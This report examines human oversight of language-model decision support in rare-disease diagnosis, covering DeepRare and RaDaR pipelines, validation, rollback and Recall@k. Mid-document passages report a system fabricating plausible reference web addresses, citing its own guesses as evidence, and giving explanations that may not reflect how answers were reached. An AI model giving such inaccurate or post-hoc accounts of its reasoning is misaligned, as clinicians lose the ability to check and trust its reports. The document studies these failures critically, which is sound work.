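# Human oversight of language-model decision support in rare-disease diagnosis: expert authority, validation and rollback

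## Rare-disease diagnosis and where a language model enters it

In Europe, a disease is defined as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) report that more than 6,000 rare diseases are known and that about 30 million people in Europe and 300 million worldwide live with one. An estimated 72% of the diseases are genetic, and 70% begin in childhood.

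Hospitals and research groups have begun to use language models, programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text, to help diagnose rare diseases. Such a system typically takes in a patient's record and returns a ranked list of diseases that might explain the findings. A physician must then decide what to do with the list, often without ever having seen a case of the disease in question, and someone must notice when the system is wrong. What kind of oversight can work depends a good deal on how clinicians diagnose rare diseases.

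### Why the search takes years

Faye and colleagues surveyed 6,507 European patients and relatives for EURORDIS, a federation of patient organisations, and found a median of about nine months between first symptom and confirmed diagnosis. The mean was much higher, at 4.7 years, because a quarter of the patients waited more than five years. The figure of about five years given in most accounts is therefore close to the mean but far longer than the typical wait. Patients whose symptoms began between the ages of 2 and 9 waited longer, with a mean of 8.8 years and a median of two years.

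The survey is limited because it counted only people who were eventually diagnosed, and it recruited many of them through patient organisations and social media. Regional studies report broadly similar delays. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports a mean of 3.4 years among 7,909 Italian patients, 46% of whom waited more than a year. A Spanish study of 324 patients in Galicia, summarised in the review *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, found a delay of 4.8 years.

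Most of this time passes after the patient first sees a doctor. In the EURORDIS survey, the first medical contact came about five months after the first symptom on average, and diagnosis took another 4.3 years. Of the patients surveyed, 22% consulted eight or more professionals and 73% had at least one misdiagnosis, which the survey defined to include symptoms that doctors neglected or attributed to psychological causes.

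Diagnosis is slow partly because doctors so rarely see any one of these diseases. A family doctor with 2,000 patients has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of having even one patient with a disease that affects 1 in 100,000, and there are thousands of such diseases to keep in mind. Specialists in any one disease work in a few centres, often far away. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 patients in a Spanish registry, found that the odds of waiting more than a year were about twice as high for patients who had to travel outside their home province to see a specialist, and 2.6 times as high for those who saw more than ten specialists. Seeing many specialists is surely a result of a long search as well as a cause. A wait of more than six months for referral contributed more to delay than any other waiting period in the study.

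### One child, from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis

Lena, an invented girl, is late learning to sit up, has weak muscles, and has her first seizure at fourteen months. Her parents decide to take her to a paediatrician, who could wait but decides to refer her to a neurologist. The neurologist looks for the common causes of seizures, finds none, and decides to send her to a clinical geneticist. She could have stayed at any of these stages for years.

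The geneticist examines Lena and records the findings as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms that lets software compare a patient's findings with the features of diseases. "Seizure", for instance, has the code HP:0001250. The geneticist's choice of terms matters because a program that receives only those terms cannot recover what the geneticist left out.

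The diseases in the comparison come from catalogues. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) is a controlled list of diseases with text about their genes, variants and clinical features, and it concentrates on conditions that arise from a single gene. Orphanet covers rare diseases with and without a single-gene cause, arranges them in a hierarchy, and adds treatments and expert centres, as *Rare-disease data standards* explains. The catalogues divide up diseases differently and can use the same name for different ones. Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025), in *Mondo*, give the example of "Hoffman syndrome", which is an exact synonym for a muscle and thyroid disorder in Orphanet and for an immune deficiency with limb malformations in OMIM. Two programs can therefore return the same name for different diseases. The authors' own catalogue, Mondo, addresses this by reconciling 21 such resources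 into more than 25,000 disease concepts, about 22,000 of them human, and giving each a permanent identifier.

With the parents' consent, the geneticist orders exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of nearly all genes, or 1–2% of the genome. A panel of selected genes would be cheaper but cover less, while whole-genome sequencing would cover more. The laboratory's software compares Lena's sequence with a reference genome and lists every difference in a variant file. *Congenital hearing loss*, an account of gene-panel testing in England, reports that a whole genome has 3–4 million differences; an exome has tens of thousands. Nearly all are harmless. Filters remove variants that are common in the population, software ranks variants higher if they are in genes that fit Lena's HPO terms, and a laboratory geneticist examines the few that remain.

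The laboratory geneticist then decides how to classify each one. Most laboratories follow a guideline that the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued together in 2015. It sets out 28 criteria, such as how common the variant is and whether it travels with the disease in a family, and rules for combining them into one of five classes:

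- **Pathogenic**: a probability above 99% that the variant causes disease.
- **Likely pathogenic**: above 90%.
- **Uncertain significance**: anywhere from 10 to 90%.
- **Likely benign**: below 10%.
- **Benign**: the class with the strongest evidence that the variant is harmless.

*Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* reports that the committee called the 90% threshold arbitrary, but judged it high enough for physicians to act on and for later downgrades to be infrequent. Only the two upper classes have clinical consequences, such as a diagnosis, treatment or the testing of relatives, according to *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity*.

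Lena has a variant in a gene already linked to epilepsy with developmental delay, but no laboratory has reported this exact variant before. This is normal. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) note in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* that 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, the public database of classifications, have only one submitting laboratory, which suggests that most of the variants occur in only one known person. The laboratory classifies Lena's variant as uncertain.

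When laboratories later reclassify uncertain variants, 75 to 95% of them move towards benign, as Mighton and colleagues report from earlier studies. At this stage it would be easy to read too much into Lena's variant, because the gene fits and the family has waited a long time for an answer. The geneticist can gather more evidence. Tests of both parents show whether the variant is new in the child; other options include enzyme measurements, RNA analysis and a search for the variant in affected and unaffected relatives. Neither of Lena's parents carries it. Given that result and the variant's absence from population databases, the laboratory geneticist raises it to likely pathogenic, confirms its presence by a second method, and signs the report.

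The report describes a variant. The geneticist makes the clinical judgement about whether that variant explains Lena's condition, often after discussion with neurologists and laboratory staff. The geneticist tells the parents the diagnosis, and they decide what to do with it, for instance before another pregnancy.

The ACMG and its partners have drafted version 4.0 of the standard, which will use a points system to split the wide middle class of uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups. In June 2026 ClinGen, a consortium that curates evidence on genes and variants, still labelled the draft's calculator a pilot tool, not for clinical use.

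### Flagging, proposing and reanalysing

Software can enter Lena's story at quite different moments, and claims about "AI for rare disease" often run them together.

ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, searches the whole hospital's records for children whom nobody suspects of having a rare disease. According to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*, it is rules-based, draws on about 300,000 patient charts and flags 5 to 10 patients a month. When a record meets the criteria, the program alerts the care team without naming a disease, and the team reviews the child and may order a referral for genetic testing. By the time it flagged one boy, Antony, he had had more than 100 outpatient appointments across six specialty clinics and 30 trips to the emergency department, according to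 the Canadian Rare Disease Network's *World-first AI algorithm developed by CHEO researchers leads to rare disease diagnosis*. Genome-wide sequencing showed that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome, and further testing found it in his brothers and mother.

In August, Spichak (2026) reported 21 new diagnoses and a "70% success rate" for ThinkRare in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, but gave no denominator. The CHEO Research Institute (2026) had reported in February that clinicians had referred 41 flagged children to genetics and that 70% "of those with results" had a diagnosis, but it did not state how many had results. Twenty-one diagnoses at 70% would fit 30 children with results, but this estimate combines figures from two announcements made six months apart.

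The 70% therefore describes children whom the rules flagged, whom a clinician then thought worth referring, and whose tests had come back. It is a good yield for a genetics clinic. The University of Ottawa compares it with about one third for conventional referrals, though the two groups of children may differ in more than how they were referred. The figure does not measure how many children with rare diseases the rules missed, which would be the most useful number for judging a tool meant to find overlooked patients.

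Studies of other flagging tools report fuller counts. PheIndex, a 13-criterion score for children up to age three, flagged 1,088 of 93,154 live births, and *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* reports 90% sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and 97% specificity (the share of unaffected children it does not flag). Those percentages come from chart review and cannot apply to the whole population, because a 3% false-positive rate across 93,154 births would produce nearly 2,800 false alarms, more than twice the number of children flagged. In Britain, Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) ran a tool called MendelScan on the records of 68,705 primary-care patients and had a doctor review every record it flagged (*Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*).

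None of these three tools, as described, relies on a language model. Their rules work on coded entries, but much of the important information about a child is in letters and clinic notes. Spichak reports that CHEO's next version of ThinkRare will use language models to read that text.

A language model can also propose a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might account for a patient's findings. Most new systems aim to do this. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes one, DeepRare, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present another, RaDaR, in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. In Lena's case, the neurologist might have typed in her history and received a list of five possible diseases. A related tool, RareDAI from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026), recommends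 which genetic test to order but does not propose a diagnosis.

The last use is reanalysis, a fresh look at an unsolved patient's existing genetic data in light of newer knowledge. If Lena's exome had given no answer, her data would have stayed on file while researchers went on linking genes to diseases. Few departments have the expert hours that reanalysis takes, which makes it an attractive job for software. Spichak reports that a team at Boston Children's Hospital using an OpenAI model reached 18 diagnoses among 376 unsolved cases.

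Mistakes have different consequences in these settings. A needless flag leads to a review and perhaps a test, but if a child is missed, there is no record of the error. A wrong disease on a differential can lead the neurologist to pursue it for months. In reanalysis, after everyone has waited years for an answer, a tired team may accept a plausible variant on thin evidence.

### Expert authority, validation and rollback

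Expert authority is the power of a qualified clinician to accept, change, reject or ignore a suggestion, with the time and information to use that power. A paediatrician who may overrule a list of five diseases, but has never seen any of them and has only ten minutes, lacks this authority in practice. Doctors can check a suggestion about a common illness against hundreds of remembered patients, but they have no such memory for rare ones. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist whom Spichak interviewed, suggests that AI errors may therefore be harder to detect in rare diseases, because people learn poorly from sparse and uncertain evidence. This is her inference from earlier studies, and it is a reasonable one. Specialists could fill the gap, but there are too few of them. Catherine Brownstein, who directs the genetic investigations at Boston Children's, told Spichak that she had spent six years of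 her doctorate on one family.

Validation means testing whether a system works on patients like those it will be used for, judged against diagnoses that experts treat as correct. Because hospitals keep their records differently, validation has to be local as well as general, and McMaster Children's Hospital is running its own external validation of ThinkRare before using it. Rare diseases are hard to validate on because there are so few cases of each. The main test set for RaDaR has 12,938 cases spread over 3,727 diseases, or about three and a half per disease. Even if a system correctly names a certain disease in three cases out of three, that is weak evidence, since a system that recognised the disease only 37% of the time would do the same by luck about once in twenty tries (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A score pooled over thousands of diseases can be precise and still may show almost nothing about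 how well the system recognises the disease that a particular child has.

Rollback means returning to an earlier validated version of a deployed system, or to working without the system. The technical step may be quick, but knowing when to take it is harder because rare-disease results arrive slowly. Suppose an update to a tool like ThinkRare cut the share of referred children who receive a diagnosis from 70% to 50%. By a standard calculation (a 5% risk of false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), the tool's operators would need about 44 completed results to distinguish the fall from chance. That is more children than CHEO had referred through ThinkRare by February 2026. A fault that affected a single disease could go unnoticed for years. Restoring the old version also doesn't help a family that has already been given a wrong diagnosis. Someone has to find the family and correct the record,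 a separate task called diagnosis withdrawal in this report.

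## How a patient record becomes a ranked list of diseases

DeepRare returns its five suggested diseases with a short explanation and references for each. It is an "agentic" system, in which a central language model calls other programs and uses their results. Its developers in Shanghai call this central model the host and use DeepSeek-V3 for it by default. A clinic letter like Lena's goes through about eight steps to become the list, and a physician who sees only the list cannot tell which step went wrong.

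### DeepRare step by step

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* represents a patient's case as *I* = {*P*, *G*}. *P* is the patient's findings, given as free text (*T*), HPO terms (*H*) or both. *G* is the variant file from exome sequencing. Either *P* or *G* may be missing, but not both. A memory bank, *M*, starts empty and collects text for later steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Added to memory |
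|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standardise the findings | *T*, or *H* if there is no text | Standard HPO terms, *P̂* | Nothing |
| 2. Search literature and similar cases | *P̂*, *M*, search depth *N* | Page summaries and matching cases, *E*(hpo) | *E*(hpo), together with step 3 |
| 3. Run phenotype tools | *P̂* | Suggested diseases, *Y*(hpo) | *Y*(hpo) |
| 4. Draft a first list | *P̂*, *M* | First list, *D′* | Nothing |
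| 5. Rank variants, revise the list | *G*, then *M* and *D′* | Ranked variants, *Ĝ*, and revised list, *D″* | *D″* |
| 6. Search on each candidate | *D″*, *M* | Documents on each disease, *E*(disease) | *E*(disease) |
| 7. Self-reflection | *D″*, *M*, and *P̂*, *Ĝ* and *T* together | Surviving diseases, *D* | Nothing |
| 8. Explain, or start again | *D*, patient data, *M* | Final list *D* with rationale *R*; if *D* is empty, a new pass with a larger *N* | Nothing |

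DeepRare first prompts a language model to pull the findings out of the letter, then prompts it again to put them into HPO's wording. A program called BioLORD turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of all standard HPO terms. It keeps the closest term if the similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and otherwise drops the finding. "Seizure" in Lena's letter would match at once, but a parent's description of odd stiffening after meals might match no term closely enough and be dropped.

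DeepRare then uses the terms as search queries. It tries Bing, Google and DuckDuckGo in that order, stops at the first that works, and takes the top five pages. It also searches medical sources, including PubMed and local copies of Orphanet and OMIM. A smaller language model condenses each page into a paragraph and discards pages unrelated to medicine. Meanwhile, a case search compares Lena's terms with those of 67,795 earlier patients, picks the 50 closest, and reorders them with a model trained on medical searches. The smaller language model then outputs yes or no for whether Lena and an earlier patient probably have the same disease.

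In the third step, DeepRare uses two older tools, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, which match HPO terms against diseases or published cases. Each tool returns five suggestions, and a language model adds five more from its training alone. DeepRare rewrites all the suggestions as plain sentences for the host, which uses them and the search results to draft the first list.

If there is a variant file, a program called Exomiser ranks the variants and the host revises its list. The developers instruct the host to give Exomiser's results priority and to treat the findings and the earlier list as supporting evidence. Without a variant file, the first list moves to the next step unchanged.

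DeepRare next matches each disease name on the list to an entry in Orphanet or OMIM, again with a threshold of 0.8, and drops any disease that has no match. This step could drop a correct diagnosis listed under an unusual name. It could also lead the search to the wrong disease when the name is one like "Hoffman syndrome", which the two catalogues use for different diseases. DeepRare then repeats the search for each remaining disease.

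For self-reflection, the host receives the patient's data again, along with the original letter, which restores some of the timing and context that the HPO terms left out. The host has to label each candidate correct or incorrect and give reasons. If it labels them all incorrect, DeepRare increases the search depth and starts over, with the rejected list still in the memory bank.

The published algorithm repeats until at least one disease survives self-reflection, with no limit on the number of passes and no way to conclude that no known disease fits. The instructions for the final list also call for five rare diseases, even if fewer survived. A list of five rare diseases is therefore not evidence that the patient has a rare disease. The developers demonstrate a classifier that first separates rare from common presentations, but it is an optional add-on.

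### Exomiser and RaDaR

Exomiser is much older than DeepRare and uses no language model. It takes a variant file and a list of HPO terms. In the DeepRare configuration, it first removes common variants, keeps the remaining ones that change a protein or affect splicing (how a cell joins the pieces of a gene's message), and checks them against patterns of inheritance. Three prediction programs estimate how damaging each remaining variant is. Exomiser then compares the patient's terms with the features of diseases linked to each gene, and with the features of animals in which the equivalent gene is faulty. It also raises the scores of genes that are close, in networks of interacting genes, to genes already linked to similar features. Each gene receives a variant score, a phenotype score and a combined score, which a geneticist can examine separately to see why the gene ranks high.

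Exomiser cannot weigh anything outside those inputs, and two cases in the DeepRare paper's supplement show what can happen when a language model reinterprets its output. One patient had impaired vision, farsightedness, astigmatism and an abnormal retina. Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first and left the reference diagnosis, optic atrophy 1, out of its five suggestions. The host ranked optic atrophy first because a truncating variant in the *OPA1* gene fitted the eye findings. Another patient had delayed growth and a kidney disorder, renal tubular acidosis. The host ranked a disease first because of a variant that ClinVar lists as benign or likely benign, citing Exomiser's high score of 0.993. The reference diagnosis, a different disease of the same gene, came second. The host's explanation advised re-evaluating the variant, but a geneticist would want to see the ClinVar classification before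 the ranking.

RaDaR, by contrast, is a single model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It reads the full text of a record and writes out its reasoning, then its suggestions, without searching the web, consulting a case bank or converting the record to HPO terms. Chen and colleagues started from an existing reasoning model and trained it on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones.

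To make a synthetic case, they sampled a disease's findings according to their frequency in Orphanet. They replaced a few with vaguer terms, added findings from similar diseases, and dropped some findings to imitate incomplete records. GPT-4o wrote a case history from the list without the disease's name, then corrected it once given the name. This method can produce training cases for diseases with almost no published patients, but not for those without a list of findings in Orphanet. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases remain outside the training set.

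The two designs also draw on knowledge stored in different places. The DeepRare paper cites an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. DeepRare can look up a newly discovered disease through its searches, while RaDaR would need further training or a description of the disease in its input.

### How much the conversion to terms costs

Chen and colleagues tested how much worse RaDaR performs when it receives only phenotype terms instead of full text. They used inpatient admission records from three hospitals and measured top-5 recall, the share of patients whose reference diagnosis was among the first five suggestions. They also ran DeepRare on the same records and reported how far its recall fell below that of RaDaR with full text. We subtracted those gaps from RaDaR's full-text recall to get DeepRare's recall, shown in the last column.

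| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% | 32.23% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% | 37.14% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% | 62.96% |

RaDaR's own developers reported the gap of 21 to 35 points between the two systems. RaDaR read the whole record, while DeepRare ran in its default configuration, which does most of its searching and matching on HPO terms. When RaDaR also had only HPO terms, it was slightly ahead of DeepRare at Peking Union and behind it at the other two hospitals. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of the full record than of which system reasons better.

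Chen and colleagues also tested DeepRare without all its parts. PubCaseFinder was unavailable when they ran the test in May 2026, and they could use only the portion of the case bank that DeepRare's developers had released. It is hard to say how much this affected the results. In the developers' own tests, adding the case search to GPT-4o raised its top-1 recall from 35% to 70% on one collection of metabolic cases, but made no difference on outpatients from a German hospital. Even with all the parts, results on the two smaller hospital sets would be sensitive to individual cases, since one patient at Xijing changes the score by almost four percentage points.

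Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*. They tested their model, RareSeek-R1, on 4,306 records from the institutions that had supplied its training data. The model ranked the correct disease first in 68.4% of cases when given the full text and in 19.2% when given extracted phenotype terms. The researchers attribute the difference to evidence that HPO terms miss, such as the course of the illness, response to treatment, imaging and family history.

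They also list the patient's own genetic findings, which make the disease much easier to name. Chen and colleagues cut each record just before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, but the remaining text may still contain specialised tests and treatments that doctors chose because they were getting close to a diagnosis. Some of the full text's advantage may therefore come from diagnostic work already done. Lena's first letter, with three findings and no test results, would contain much less of that work.

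The quality of the terms matters at least as much for Exomiser. It ranked the correct disease first in only 5.7% of cases when it used terms that software had extracted from Yang and colleagues' hospital records. On RareBench, a public collection whose cases list core findings, it did so in 23.2% of cases, and its first ten suggestions contained the correct disease about as often as RareSeek-R1's did (57.5% and 57.7%). Yang and colleagues then filtered the terms from the hospital records, keeping only those that match the known features of the confirmed disease. In the patients with the most matching terms, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. Nobody could apply that filter in practice, because it requires the diagnosis, but the result suggests that irrelevant terms cause much of Exomiser's poor performance on the hospital records. An experienced geneticist who picks Lena's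 terms by hand does part of this filtering.

### Where the errors enter

The first errors arise in extraction. DeepRare's developers had five physicians judge the terms that three methods extracted from about 366 clinical records. The physicians rated DeepRare's output incorrect for 13.1% of the records, against 58.4% for DeepSeek-V3 with a simple prompt. Even at the lower rate, about one patient in eight enters the search with a faulty description.

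The developers found three main kinds of mistake. Sometimes the software chose a neighbouring term, such as "stereotyped behavior" for stereotyped speech. Sometimes it added an inference, such as "sepsis" from "autoinflammatory syndrome". It also dropped qualifiers, turning "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" into "hypoglycemia; seizures". That loss matters for a child like Lena, because seizures provoked by low blood sugar point to quite different diseases from seizures that arise on their own.

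For errors further along, the developers sampled 200 cases in which the reference diagnosis was not among DeepRare's five suggestions. Three specialists reviewed each failure and assigned it to one of five groups:

- **Misweighted findings (82 cases, 41.0%)**: the argument hung together, but the host gave a finding too much or too little importance. In one example it made much of a positive antinuclear antibody test, which is common in many conditions, and too little of a markedly low alkaline phosphatase, which is far more specific.
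- **Clinical mimics (77 cases, 38.5%)**: the host chose a disease that looks the same on HPO terms but has a different molecular cause.
- **Related diseases (31 cases, 15.5%)**: the suggestion was a separate disease with a related underlying process.
- **Factual errors in the reasoning (5 cases, 2.5%)**.
- **Evidence-linking errors (5 cases, 2.5%)**: the host misused information that it had retrieved.

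Errors caused by mimics need a different remedy from errors caused by misweighting. One newborn in the supplement had high blood ammonia, brain swelling and poor feeding. DeepRare ranked ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency first, but the reference diagnosis was carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, a defect in the same pathway. A urine test for orotic acid often distinguishes the two, but its result was not in the input, so more reasoning over the same findings would not have helped. A list with this kind of error can still be useful, because a physician who knew the test was missing could have ordered it.

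Misweighting is a more serious problem because readers can notice it only if they know which findings are specific to which disease, and a non-specialist consulting DeepRare is likely to lack that knowledge.

The two smallest groups are less reassuring than they look because the five categories don't cover findings that extraction lost or altered. The sample also came from tests on HPO terms alone, so it contains no errors in reading variants. Misweighting can also be hard to distinguish from factual error. In another published failure, the reference diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a form of kidney scarring that was also among the patient's listed findings. DeepRare ranked CREST syndrome, a form of systemic sclerosis, first. Its explanation cited Raynaud phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold) and telangiectasia (visibly widened small blood vessels) as support,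 but a quick check of the record would have shown that neither was among the patient's listed findings.

Results can also depend on which language model is used. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from RaDaR's, gave a panel of models the same first-visit information and compared their top-five lists. The average overlap was 0.18 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in both lists. Two lists of five score 0.11 if they share one disease and 0.25 if they share two, so a typical pair of models agreed on one or two diseases out of five. DeepRare's developers report that changing the host language model has little effect on average scores, but models with similar averages can still produce very different lists for the same patient.

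### What "95.4% agreement" refers to

The abstract of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning chains, and presents this as confirmation that the chains are valid and traceable. However, the study assessed only the references, and 95.4% is the average share per case that physicians judged acceptable. Ten rare-disease physicians reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians per case. They saw the patient's information, the suggested diagnoses and the reference list, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the system's diagnostic decision.

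A physician who follows a DeepRare reference will usually find a real and relevant source, but that source can be relevant to a wrong diagnosis. For example, a sound article about Cornelia de Lange syndrome can support the claim that the syndrome includes joined eyebrows and short stature without showing that a particular child has it. The audit also did not count cases where the system failed to cite evidence against its own suggestion. The host's instructions favor supporting evidence, since they call for reasons why each disease fits and as many references as possible.

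Some of the references that the physicians rejected were invented web addresses. When DeepRare had no actual link to a source, it sometimes produced a plausible address for a page that did not exist, even though its instructions forbid invented references. The developers describe a final check for such cases, which tests whether an address has the right form and whether a server responds, counting a redirect as a response. This catches dead links, but it would pass a working page about another disease, or a missing page that a website redirects to its front page.

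Some of the references the host cites in support of its conclusion are the system's own guesses, not outside evidence. In one published failure, 5 of the 15 listed references were earlier suggestions from a language model inside DeepRare. In the case of the newborn with high ammonia, the printed explanation cites reference numbers up to 15, but the list stops at 11. One of the "similar cases" it cites for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency was a patient with propionic acidaemia, a different disease.

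### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually led to the answer. A medically correct explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a doctor might recognise a face from a textbook photograph and then justify the diagnosis by listing textbook criteria. This matters because physicians use explanations to decide how far to trust a suggestion. If the stated reasons had no part in producing the answer, checking them shows whether the answer is defensible but doesn't reveal what might have misled the system.

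To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the explanation is not enough. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, makes this point and cites two general studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers with biasing cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justified answers after the fact on ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between them. The review found at least one medical study that tested faithfulness directly, by redacting information and observing the result.

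*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. If that holds for diagnosis, a good score is no reason to trust a system's explanations. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently across clinically similar cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Basu and Chakraborty in which deleting individual reasoning steps often left the answer unchanged.

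*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) takes a more favourable view, concluding that its results rule out superficial pattern-matching. The study scored ten models' diagnoses and the reasoning behind them in 3,033 combinations of case and model, and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two scores. This shows that good diagnoses tend to come with good reasoning, but not how the models reach their answers. The correlation would look the same if a model first arrived at an answer and then wrote the best justification for it, because a correct diagnosis is easier to justify well.

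None of these four papers is specifically about rare diseases, and the published evaluations of DeepRare and RaDaR report no test of faithfulness. The design of both systems gives some reason for caution. DeepRare writes its final explanation after a self-reflection step has selected the diseases. The host receives the verdicts from that step, but its instructions forbid it to name them as a type of source, so the explanation deliberately omits part of what shaped the list.

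RaDaR learned to reason from examples written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 got a case wrong, Chen and colleagues gave it the correct disease and had it try again, keeping the reasoning if the second attempt reached the right answer. In some training examples, DeepSeek-R1 was therefore reasoning towards an answer it had already been given. In the next stage of training, the researchers rewarded reasoning that ended in the correct diagnosis over reasoning that did not. This makes correct answers more likely, but it does not directly train RaDaR to base its answers on the reasoning it gives.

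A hospital could test the explanations itself. If an explanation cites Lena's low muscle tone as decisive, someone can delete that finding and run the case again. An unchanged list would not prove the explanation unfaithful, since her other findings might be enough to produce the same ranking. But if deleting the supposedly decisive findings hardly ever changed the list across many patients, the explanations would deserve little weight.

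### Where an expert could step in

Clinicians have their clearest chance to correct DeepRare's web application before the analysis begins. After a clinician enters the history, the application shows the HPO terms it has assigned, and the clinician can change, add or remove terms. Checking them is probably the most valuable way for an expert to spend a few minutes on a case, because nearly every later step depends on them. Lena's geneticist could restore a lost qualifier or remove a finding that the software had inferred.

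The developers describe no comparable way to edit later results, though the memory bank already holds most of the information this would require. An interface could show which earlier patients the case search had accepted as similar, along with their diagnoses and how doctors confirmed them. It could also show the suggestions from PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder and the language model side by side before the host merges them, so that a specialist could see whether several sources or only one had suggested a disease. To review the variants, a laboratory geneticist would need to see the classification, the pattern of inheritance and, as in Lena's case, the parents' results next to each gene.

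Showing the verdicts from self-reflection would also help, especially for diseases the host rejected, because a specialist who disagrees with a rejection can restore the disease only if it is visible. When diseases mimic each other, the useful correction is often a further test, so the specialist needs a way to recommend one instead of choosing among the five names.

RaDaR has fewer points where an expert can intervene. The expert can correct the record, read the reasoning and run the model again, but has no list of terms or retrieved cases to inspect between the record and the reasoning. There are also fewer steps where a finding can be lost before it reaches the model.

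Each correction in DeepRare requires another run, which Chen and colleagues estimate takes 5 to 10 minutes per case. One correction could therefore take up all of a ten-minute paediatric appointment.

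## How Recall@k is computed and what it can establish

Developers usually sum up how well a diagnostic system ranks diseases with one number, Recall@k. It is the share of test cases in which the reference diagnosis, the one that the researchers treat as correct, is among the system's first *k* suggestions. For *N* cases:

Recall@k = (1/*N*) × (number of cases whose reference diagnosis has rank *k* or better)

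Suppose a hospital runs a system on ten solved cases. The reference diagnosis is absent from the system's list in the sixth and ninth cases, and its ranks in the other eight are, in order, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 3, 1 and 6.

| *k* | Cases found | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

All four percentages describe the same ten lists, so a score means little without its *k*. The measure also ignores order within the first *k* names. At *k* = 5, a correct diagnosis in fourth place counts as much as one in first.

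A larger *k* includes the correct disease for more patients but gives the physician more wrong names to read. Chen and colleagues chose *k* = 5 for RaDaR because they judged five names enough to include plausible alternatives and few enough for a clinician to review. Each case has one reference diagnosis, so at least four of the five names count as wrong.

A large test of Exomiser, the older ranking program, gives an estimate of how much extra reading a longer list requires. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, ran it on 5,213 published cases. The correct disease was among its first three suggestions in 46.3% of cases and among its first ten in 58.5%. Extending the list from three to ten for 100 patients would therefore mean reading 700 more names to find about 12 more diagnoses, or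 about 57 names for each. A laboratory geneticist may find that worthwhile, but a paediatrician with ten minutes can't look up ten unfamiliar diseases.

### Which patients enter the count

*N* depends on which patients the researchers keep, and they may exclude many before scoring. DeepRare's developers started with 42,248 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, according to the preprint of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*. They removed 28,150 who had no rare-disease diagnosis and 8,278 whose information was incomplete, which left 5,820. They set aside the most recent 975 cases as a test set, and DeepRare ranked the reference diagnosis first in 58% of them.

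The developers counted a record as complete if software could extract findings from it and match them to HPO terms. This excluded 59% of the hospital's rare-disease patients before the test, largely because DeepRare's own method of describing patients didn't work on their records. Some of these records may also have lacked a definite diagnosis, which is needed to score a case. But a hospital that uses DeepRare can't exclude a child because her letter converts poorly to HPO terms. If the test period had the same share of unusable records and each counted as a miss, recall would fall from 58% to about 24%. This is a lower bound, because a clinician could enter the missing terms by hand.

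Researchers also choose where to cut off each record. RaDaR's main test set, RareArena, has one task that ends the case history before any decisive diagnostic test, such as genome sequencing, and another that ends it just before the final diagnosis. RaDaR's Recall@5 was 42.53% on the first and 70.34% on the second. A neurologist who wants help with Lena's first letter should expect recall closer to the lower figure.

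### Who decides that an answer matches

A grader has to know that "Riley-Day syndrome" and "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III" are the same disease, and has to decide how to score answers that are only close. Suppose Lena's reference diagnosis is one numbered subtype of a genetic epilepsy, and the system's list includes only the family that subtype belongs to. Her neurologist could use the family name to choose the right gene panel, but her parents still wouldn't know which gene is at fault. Studies differ on whether such an answer counts as a hit.

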